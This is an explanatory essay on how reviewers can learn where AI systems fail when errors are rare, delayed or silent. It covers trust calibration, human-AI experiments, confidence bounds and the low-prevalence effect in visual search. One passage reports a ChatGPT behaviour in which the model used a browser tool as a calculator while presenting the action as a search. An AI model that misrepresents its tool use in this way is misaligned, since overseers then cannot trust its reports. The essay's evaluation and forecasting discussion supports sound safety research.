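# Learning where an AI system fails when its errors are rare or cannot be observed

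## What it means to know where an AI fails

People who work with an AI system have to decide whether to accept, check or overrule each output. The system's overall accuracy is a limited guide, because errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of cases, which are not necessarily the ones people find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "jagged frontier" for this pattern, in which a system fails surprisingly on some easy tasks but succeeds on hard ones. Learning theory, the psychology of expertise and attention, and experiments with people who use or check AI all bear on whether people can learn where a system fails.

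A *failure region* is a describable set of cases on which a system errs much more often than it does on average. The description matters because a radiologist can act on "scans from the old machine" but can do little with a list of past mistakes that have nothing in common. The *base rate of failure* is the share of all cases on which the system is wrong. Judging whether an output is wrong requires a *ground truth*, the correct answer or actual outcome to compare it with. *Feedback* is information that reaches a person about whether an output was right. Ground truth can exist without feedback, as when a hospital's records hold the outcome for years but the doctor who relied on the prediction never learns it.

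Someone who knows a system's failure regions can practise *local distrust*, relying less on the system inside those regions while still relying on it elsewhere.

### Trust overall and trust case by case

The standard vocabulary for this comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. For example, a busy operator may not have time to switch on a system she trusts.

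*Calibration*, in their account, is how well a person's trust matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads people to reject automation that would have helped them. Calibration can also be defined for behaviour, as the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates levels of capability. It is poor if a person's trust barely changes when a system's accuracy drops from 99% to 85%.

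*Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the system. Lee and See distinguish functional from temporal specificity. Functional specificity is high when trust follows the capabilities of separate functions and modes rather than the system as a whole. Temporal specificity concerns changes from moment to moment, including those that occur when a new situation alters what the system can do. A failure region can involve either kind, depending on whether a function or a circumstance defines it.

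Trust in a system can be well calibrated overall yet have no specificity. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Even if the crew's trust had perfectly matched the equipment's long-run record, it would have been too high that day.

### A thousand cases

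Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and errs on 1% of them. One kind of case makes up 5% of the total, and the system errs on 15% of those.

| | Cases | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure region | 50 | 7.5 | 15% |
| Everything else | 950 | 2.5 | about 0.26% |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

Three quarters of the expected errors fall in a twentieth of the cases, and an output inside the region is about 57 times as likely to be wrong as one outside it. Overall accuracy doesn't show this concentration, because a system whose ten errors fell at random would also be 99% accurate, though its users would have no region to learn. Even if the error rate inside the region doubled to 30%, overall accuracy would fall only from 99% to 98.25%.

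The value of knowing where a system fails depends on the costs of checking and of missing an error. Suppose a full check costs one unit and always reveals the error, while an error that gets through costs 20. A check is then worthwhile wherever the chance of error exceeds 5%. A user who knows only the average error rate of 1% checks nothing and loses 200 units on ten errors. Checking all 1,000 outputs would cost 1,000 units. Checking only the 50 cases in the region costs 50, and the 2.5 errors outside it cost another 50, for a total of 100. Knowing the region therefore halves the user's loss, even though the system and its average error rate are the same. She should check the outputs in the region rather than discard them, since about 42 of the 50 are right.

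### Learning with frequent errors and prompt answers

Under good conditions, people can learn where an AI fails. The clearest demonstration is a game in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), played by workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Objects pass along an assembly line, and an AI adviser named Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. The player sees a few features of each object, such as shape, colour and size. The correct labels look random to the player, so players can't get better at the task itself and can only learn when Marvin errs.

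In each round the player either accepts Marvin's recommendation or presses a "compute" button, which supplies the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation pays 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16, so accepting is profitable on average only when the chance of error is below 20%. The player receives feedback and payment immediately. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, uses the same game and payoffs and sets Marvin's initial accuracy at 80%. At that rate, a player who always accepts can expect to earn nothing, as can one who always computes, so players can expect a profit only if they accept in some cases and compute in those where Marvin is more likely to be wrong.

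The *Beyond Accuracy* experiments used 25 workers per condition. On average, the workers learned where Marvin erred, and over the rounds they narrowed the gap between their earnings and those of a player with perfect knowledge of its errors. In one worker's game, Marvin erred on small circles. After a costly mistake, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. The worker made another mistake on a small red circle before treating all small circles alike. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

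How well people learned depended on the shape of the failure region. Bansal and colleagues call a region parsimonious if a short formula describes it. Workers scored higher when one combination of two features (such as red and square) marked Marvin's errors than when two such combinations did (red and square, or small and circular). They generally scored lower as the number of visible features grew. But with the number of features held fixed, scores rose as the single combination gained terms, even though the formula got longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A narrower region may also contain fewer cases, and if so, part of the gain would not come from learning.

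Consistency mattered at least as much. In the cleanest condition, Marvin erred on every object inside the region and none outside it. In two others, he erred on 85% or 70% of the objects inside and still none outside. The share of workers who chose correctly rose over time in all three conditions, although with more noise they found it harder to trust Marvin where he was reliable. When Marvin erred on 85% of objects inside the region and 15% outside it, the share stayed near one half and hardly improved. The payoffs may partly explain this. With a 15% error rate outside the region, accepting there earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so workers had less to gain from learning, and the evidence was also less clear.

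The study's results look better than results in ordinary use would, for two reasons. First, Bansal and colleagues removed the bottom quarter of workers by performance to exclude people who were not trying, but that rule also removes people who tried and did not learn. Second, Marvin's failure regions were very obvious. The failure region in the thousand-case example has a 15% error rate, which is the rate Marvin had outside its failure region in the condition where the workers did not succeed.

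Knowledge of a failure region can also go out of date. In the companion paper's experiment, an update after 75 of 150 rounds raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new version made errors where the old one had been right, players did worse than those who had received no update, because they had to relearn where Marvin failed.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier work has compared patterns of AI error. Two other experiments from 2026 suggest that people first respond to errors by revising their view of the system fairly broadly, rather than task by task. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures.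 Participants did ten rounds of each task and saw the correct answer after every round. Those whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, would have moved them. The paper counts any carry-over between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one task may well be good at another, but the slow revision within tasks is harder to justify.

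Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool at drawing diagrams, with one, three or five failures, and then let them bid for the chance to use it. The average bid was 27 cents with one failure, 24 with three and 21 with five. It did not differ significantly depending on whether the tool had failed on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. This comparison concerns trust in the tool overall, so it doesn't show whether people bid less for the kind of diagram that had failed.

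### Rare errors, missing truth and silent errors

Marvin erred often, the players learned the truth at once, and no mistake escaped them. Outside the laboratory each of these conditions can fail.

An AI system's errors may be *rare*. Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Yet the cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. According to The Washington Times, school officials in Austin, Texas, alleged 19 such incidents in a November 2025 letter. A passenger can take many rides without encountering a stopped school bus, and crash statistics don't include cars that pass one without hitting anybody.

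The buses carry cameras, so it was easy to establish what had happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in January 2026, after Waymo had recalled its software to fix the problem. The car stopped and sent a remote human assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. In November the federal road safety regulator opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog report based on the regulator's filing, adds Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. These accounts give the number of incidents but not the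 number of encounters with stopped buses, so the error rate in those encounters remains unknown.

The truth may also come *late or never*. Both papers by Bansal and colleagues open with a doctor whose software predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. The doctor uses the prediction to decide who enters a costly support programme. The outcome isn't known for a month. And if a patient whom the software marked as high-risk enters the programme and stays well, the doctor cannot tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked. This is *selective feedback*, which is available for only some decisions, often because of the decision itself. The game that Bansal and colleagues built to study such doctors leaves out this difficulty, since players receive a payoff after every round.

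Finally, an error may be *silent*, meaning that the output is wrong but shows no sign of error that the person checking it can see. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by the agents called "cogs". The rest were not necessarily all silent, because another agent may have caught an obvious error before the human did, and the percentages do not separate the two cases. One of the human's own mistakes illustrates silent errors better. The human supplied a measurement setting that was off by a factor of ten, and an agent caught it. A wrong value like this can be hard to notice because it is still a number in the right place.

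Each of these obstacles can occur without the others. The school bus failures were rare but were recorded on video. A readmission model could be wrong about one in five patients, and its users would still wait a month to find out. Anyone who repeats a measurement may discover a silent error the same afternoon, but nothing prompts them to repeat it. Collecting more cases helps when errors are rare, and waiting or following up systematically helps when the truth is known only later, but neither makes a silent error visible to someone who reads the output.

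The two problems are worse together. Suppose that, in the same thousand cases, a reviewer learns of an error only when she follows up on something odd in the output, and that she notices 12% of errors, as the human did in two of the X-ray experiments. She will find about one error in the whole run. From what she finds, she would estimate the error rate inside the region at 1.8%, well below the 5% at which a full check is worthwhile, so she will leave unchecked the cases that most need it. Reviewing a hundred times as many cases would not correct her estimate. She would find some 90 errors among 5,000 cases in the region, which is a much firmer estimate of the same wrong number. She could at least see that errors were more common there than elsewhere, but only if errors inside the region are about as easy to notice as errors outside it.

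## How many cases it takes to locate rare failures

A reviewer needs many cases to learn where a system fails, even if they learn the truth about each case immediately and forget nothing. This is because errors are rare and only a small share of cases is relevant to any one failure region.

### What a flawless record rules out

If a system fails on a share *p* of cases, and cases are drawn independently from the same mix, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. So a reviewer who sees no failures in 300 cases can put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

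The bound for any other *n* comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have performed a procedure more than 30 times without a disastrous complication.

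The bound applies to the whole mix of cases, and the bound for any part of the mix is much looser. If a region makes up 5% of cases, as in the thousand-case example, about 15 of the 300 came from it. If all 15 were correct, the upper bound on the region's error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. The rule of three, which is less accurate for so few cases, would give 20%. So a record that limits the overall error rate to 1% is compatible with a region that fails 15% of the time. Such a region would produce 15 correct cases in a row about one time in eleven.

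An upper bound can mislead a reviewer who acts on it as if it were an estimate. Every kind of case that supplied 15 of the 300 has the same 18% bound, however ordinary it is. If the reviewer checked wherever she couldn't rule out an error rate above 5%, the break-even point in the example, she would check everything, at five times the cost of checking nothing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in this way and recommends starting from prior knowledge.

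Suppose her experience with similar cases counts as much as 100 cases with one error. Adding the 15 flawless ones gives an estimated error rate of 1 in 115, or about 0.9%. This estimate is sensible for an ordinary kind of case, but it comes almost entirely from the prior. If the region's real error rate is 15%, she will leave the region unchecked until it starts to produce errors.

All of this also depends on the cases being independent and the mix of cases staying the same. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability relative to how often each kind of task comes up, with separate figures for subdomains. It excludes AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, because the outcome of one step affects the next.

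### Waiting for the first failure

The same formula gives the number of cases the reviewer needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in a region. The last column assumes that one case in 20 comes from the region.

| Error rate in the region | Cases needed from the region | Cases needed overall |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | about 380 |
| 5% | 59 | about 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | about 5,980 |
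| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 59,900 |

The overall figures are slightly low because they assume that 380 cases will include exactly 19 from the region, when 19 is only the average. Allowing for variation in that number raises the total needed from 380 to 398.

The 5% row also applies to a reviewer who wants to stop checking. She needs 59 flawless cases from the region to conclude that checks there aren't worthwhile, and she will have handled about 1,180 cases by then. To conclude the same about the system as a whole, she would need 59 flawless cases from any region.

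A first failure doesn't locate the region, however. The scan that the system misread came from the old machine, but it also came from an elderly patient, on a Tuesday, at a particular hospital. In the thousand-case example, a quarter of the errors fall outside the region. The reviewer needs several failures before she can see what they have in common, and some of the shared features will be accidental.

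### Regions that appear by chance

Suppose the reviewer has recorded ten errors among 1,000 cases and that, unlike in the earlier example, they occurred at random. She also has 200 features for each case, such as the hour or the hospital. None is related to the errors, and each applies to 5% of cases. The chance that a given feature applies to three or more of the ten errors is 1.15%, so on average about 2.3 of the 200 will. If the features are independent of one another, there is a 90% chance that at least one will.

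Three errors in 50 cases is a 6% error rate, six times the average and high enough to make checking look worthwhile. The reviewer would start checking two or three kinds of case for no benefit, and might be less careful with the others.

She can guard against false regions by requiring five errors before believing in one, which lowers the chance that any of the 200 irrelevant features qualifies to about 1 in 80. A real region with a 15% error rate would still reach five errors among its 50 cases 89% of the time. Alternatively, she can test a suspected region on the next thousand cases. A false region, with a true error rate of 1%, has a 1.4% chance of producing three or more errors again, while the real one has a chance of nearly 99%. Neither method helps much with a region that fails 1% of the time, since 50 cases from it yield half an error on average.

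Learning theory gives a general account of how considering more possibilities increases the number of cases needed. Say the reviewer has *H* candidate regions and wants to clear those that have produced no failures. A region with an error rate of 5% or more produces no failures in *n* of its own cases with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. The chance that at least one such region is wrongly cleared is at most *H* × 0.95ⁿ. To keep this below 5%, she needs 59 cases if there is one candidate region, and 162 cases from each region if there are 200.

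The standard *sample-complexity bound*, which guarantees how many examples are enough, has the same form. Suppose a learner chooses among *H* hypotheses, one of which is exactly right. After (1/ε) ln(*H*/δ) examples, every hypothesis that fits all of them has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With one hypothesis and δ = 0.05, this gives about 3/ε examples, which is the rule of three. For infinite sets of hypotheses, the VC dimension, a measure of the set's flexibility, replaces ln *H*.

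These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, yet they show why a richer set of hypotheses can require many more cases. Adding candidates raises the requirement only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of *H*. Narrow candidates raise it more. The 200 features form 19,900 pairs, and clearing all of them takes 252 cases from each pair, compared with 162 from each single feature. But if the features are independent, a pair covers only 0.25% of cases, so the reviewer would need about 100,800 cases overall, compared with 3,240 for single features. If any set of the 200 features might define a region, there are 2²⁰⁰ candidates, and the requirement grows in proportion to the number of features instead of its logarithm.

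Ordinary standards of accuracy are also too loose when errors are rare. In the example, the hypothesis that the system is always right is 99% accurate. To do better, a learner has to set ε well below 1%, and at 0.1% the bound for 200 hypotheses is about 8,300 cases. This bound assumes that some hypothesis perfectly predicts when the system errs. No hypothesis does if the system errs on only 15% of cases inside the region, and the general bound for that situation grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

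Someone who forms a theory after looking at the errors is in a worse position than this arithmetic suggests, because she doesn't know how many theories she would have considered. It helps to have reasons to suspect a few regions before looking, such as knowing which scanners produced the system's training data.

### The limits of testing

Engineers encountered these numbers when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that the chance of failure be no more than one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails once every ten billion hours on average. One copy would run for an average of more than a million years before failing, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take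 an average of 114 years.

Debugging a program until it meets the required failure rate would take too long. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen as testers removed bugs, and assumed the rates would keep falling at the same exponential pace. At ten inputs a second, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

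Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculate that, for an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

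Confidence in how the program was built doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded in all ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance of success next time at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. A strong enough prior belief could justify more confidence, but the extra confidence would come from the belief rather than the evidence. To be confident of a median life of a million hours after testing for a thousand, an observer essentially has to believe in the million hours at the start.

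In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing one can do. They reject some readers' view that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But they point out that as the number of tests grows, more depends on whether the tester can trust the *test oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output is right.

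This fits language models well, because their developers can run a million prompts in parallel and few uses demand a failure rate as low as one in a billion. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of 99.999% accuracy. By the rule of three, establishing that by plain testing takes about 300,000 flawless answers, or six million if the claim must hold in a region that supplies one case in 20. A computer can produce that many answers, but a person or program still has to grade them all correctly.

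### Extrapolating from a graded score

So far, each case has counted only as right or wrong, and a learner has gained very little information from a flawless one. She can learn more if she can also measure how close each case came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by the AI developer Anthropic.

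A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in an evaluation set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the tiny probabilities.
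3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use. For 100,000 queries, this is the top 0.001%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel, this relationship is close to linear in the tail. Jones and colleagues give a heuristic reason to expect the Gumbel here and otherwise rely on experiments.

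They tested the method on requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. Across all sizes of evaluation and deployment, 72% did, and the average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

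Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general, because it takes only a single pass to calculate. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that marked useful instructions. In that test, the method correctly predicted in three quarters of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

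Extrapolation therefore avoids the limit set by the rule of three, but it assumes that queries come from the same distribution in testing and in use, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. A small failure region can violate the second assumption. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a region where the model behaves quite differently, a set of 1,000 will probably contain no queries from that region. The ten highest scores then come from other kinds of query, and there's no reason to expect a line through them to predict how the model behaves in the missing region. Jones and colleagues note that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

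Later work has mostly tried to estimate the probability of a specified rare event directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this task from forecasting when failures will emerge at scale. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sample from the altered model. They remove the resulting bias by weighting each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This technique, *importance sampling*, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

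Angell and colleagues' results suggest that a failure region is hard to describe in a few words. They had another AI system reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Describing the region by topic would miss most of that difference. They could still predict the worst case among unseen queries, but they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides of the split. Predicting the worst case for new topics would be harder.

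*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which reaches a rare event in stages. Each stage scores the severity of the responses, keeps the prompts with the worst results and generates similar prompts from them. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes four stages to reach. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

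Length is also an unusually convenient measure because an output can be halfway to being too long, whereas a wrong date or a misread scan has no obvious halfway point. One can ask the system the same question many times and count the wrong answers, but only with an oracle that can supply the right one.

Kim and colleagues come closest to locating failures. They found that a small subset of inputs accounts for most of a model's failures, and their method shifts its sampling step by step towards the inputs that fail. This lets testers measure very low failure rates with fewer samples, and where the samples concentrate indicates where the failures lie. The search is efficient because failures cluster, which is also why overall accuracy is a poor guide. The method needs a space of inputs that the tester can describe with parameters and sample at will, which a reviewer who takes cases as they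 arrive does not have.

### When the model changes

All the evidence a learner collects concerns one version of a system. Littlewood and Strigini show that after a bug fix, an observer can be as confident as she was before the failure only if she is confident that the fix introduced no new fault. The only way they see to gain that confidence is to run the program for a long time again. They also note that in some large systems, reliability eventually levels off because another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

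After a language model is updated, failure rates measured on the old version are still partly useful, but those measurements alone can't show which rates still hold. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers had tried to predict the new rates by having the new model write the next reply in conversations with an earlier one. On their main measure of accuracy, these predictions were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed, though they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had moved.

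The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so records of the previous model's failures would not have included it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

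An individual user has far fewer cases than that. If she handles 100 a month and five of them fall in the failure region, she needs almost four months to collect the 19 cases required at a 15% error rate, and five years to collect the 299 required at 1%. If the provider replaces the model every two months, she sees about ten cases from the region per version, and even at a 15% error rate she has a one in five chance of seeing no failure there before the next version arrives. She can use her experience with the old version as a prior for the new one, but its weight should depend on how similar the two are. For software in general, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of that similarity.

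## Why people overlook failures they seldom meet

The calculations so far assume a reviewer who recognises every failure she meets. Real reviewers miss some, and they miss a larger share when failures are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. They have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a gun in a suitcase X-ray or a tumour in a scan. For someone checking an AI system's work, the target is a wrong output.

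Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to the low prevalence effect in 2005. When they cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

### Sensitivity, criterion and giving up

In signal detection theory, how well a person can tell targets from non-targets is separate from how readily she reports a target. Suppose each output seems suspicious to a reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs tend to seem more suspicious than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. She reports an error whenever her suspicion passes a threshold.

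*Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written *c*, is how far her threshold lies above or below the midpoint between those averages. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H*, which is the share of targets she reports, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of non-targets she reports by mistake:

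*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. With a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0, the reviewer catches 84% of errors and wrongly reports 16% of correct outputs as errors. If she becomes more conservative and raises her criterion to 1, her ability to tell errors from correct outputs stays the same, but she catches only 50% of errors and wrongly reports about 2% of correct outputs.

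A searcher also has to decide when to stop looking. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that changing the prevalence of targets changed people's criterion and the time they took to answer that no target was present. It did not change their sensitivity or the time they took to report a target they had found. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore proposed that prevalence affects both the criterion for judging each item a person looks at and a *quitting threshold* that determines when she gives up. A reviewer who stops reading a long AI-written report closely on page three will miss a wrong figure on page nine, even if she would have found it suspicious.

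People often have to decide when to stop searching even though they don't know what they have missed. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, suggest that they base this decision on how long they take to find the targets they do find. If so, a reviewer who finds only the obvious errors, and finds them quickly, may learn to stop too soon. But quitting can't be the whole explanation, because someone who continuously watches a changing display has no separate trials to give up on. For that kind of search, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, attribute people's tendency to miss rare targets to how much evidence they require before they respond.

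### When a conservative criterion makes sense

When targets are rare, it is partly rational to require stronger evidence before reporting one. Most mildly suspicious outputs are then correct, because there are so many more correct outputs. If only one case in 100 contained a target, a searcher with a sensitivity of 2 who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would miss 90% of targets. But in screening and checking, a miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm.

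In the thousand-case example, missing an error is 20 times as bad as doing a full check, so the reviewer should check any output that has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Suppose she can first glance at every output with no effort, with a sensitivity of 2, and then decide which ones to check. The best criterion for that decision depends on how common errors are among the cases she is reviewing.

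| Cases | Error rate | Best criterion | Errors caught | Correct outputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, treated alike | 1% | 0.83 | 57% | 3.4% |
| Failure region | 15% | −0.60 | 95% | 35% |
| Everything else | 0.26% | 1.50 | 31% | 0.6% |

If she uses the best single criterion for all 1,000 cases, she catches 5.7 of the ten errors on average and makes about 39 full checks. A separate criterion for the failure region raises the average to 7.9 errors and lowers the number of checks to about 29. A conservative criterion therefore suits most cases, but not the few that contain most of the errors. She has to know the failure region to know where to relax the criterion, and a criterion based on the overall error rate will make her miss many of the errors she could learn from.

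### How large the effect is

The most thorough summary is a July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of trials contained a target with one in which 40–60% did. The criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations more conservative at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The paper reports this as −1.80 because it subtracts the low-prevalence value from the other. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero.

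Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between studies are the more likely cause. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The average of 1.80 may well be too high, but the whole range they predict for future studies, from 0.10 to 3.50, is on the conservative side.

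Professional experience offers only limited protection. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift.

Most of these experiments used prevalences between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) studied rarer targets using Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden objects in simulated X-rays of luggage. A summary from the Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, gives the main figures. Of 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection rose in proportion to the logarithm of an item's frequency, and this relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation.

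These data come from a game in which item frequencies were not assigned at random, so some of the rare items may also have been harder to see. But the frequencies are for individual items. The other 48 items each appeared more often than the ultra-rare ones, so players saw contraband of some kind far more often than any one rare object. By analogy, a reviewer who regularly catches wrong dates in a system's output might still overlook an invented court case if she has seen only one before. The overall failure rate could then hide how poorly she detects a particular kind of failure.

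### Why accurate feedback can increase misses

Immediate feedback may make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards a conservative criterion was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86. The shift grew by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalence levels, so this feedback was associated with about as much extra shift as another 18 points of difference. Summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference (0.14 in the opposite direction), but all six estimates of their effect came from a single publication.

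The studies in this comparison may also differ in other ways. Stronger evidence comes from attempts to explain an apparently opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 trials they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. The same expansion occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. Neither warning participants that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to be consistent prevented the effect.

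If this *concept change* also occurs when people check AI, a reviewer whose system improves may start reporting flaws she once let pass, and so fail to notice the improvement. The evidence for the basic effect is fairly good but not uniform. In *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a March 2026 comment on a site that organises replications, Roeseler says that he reproduced the first study's result, but that a student he supervised failed to replicate it with online participants.

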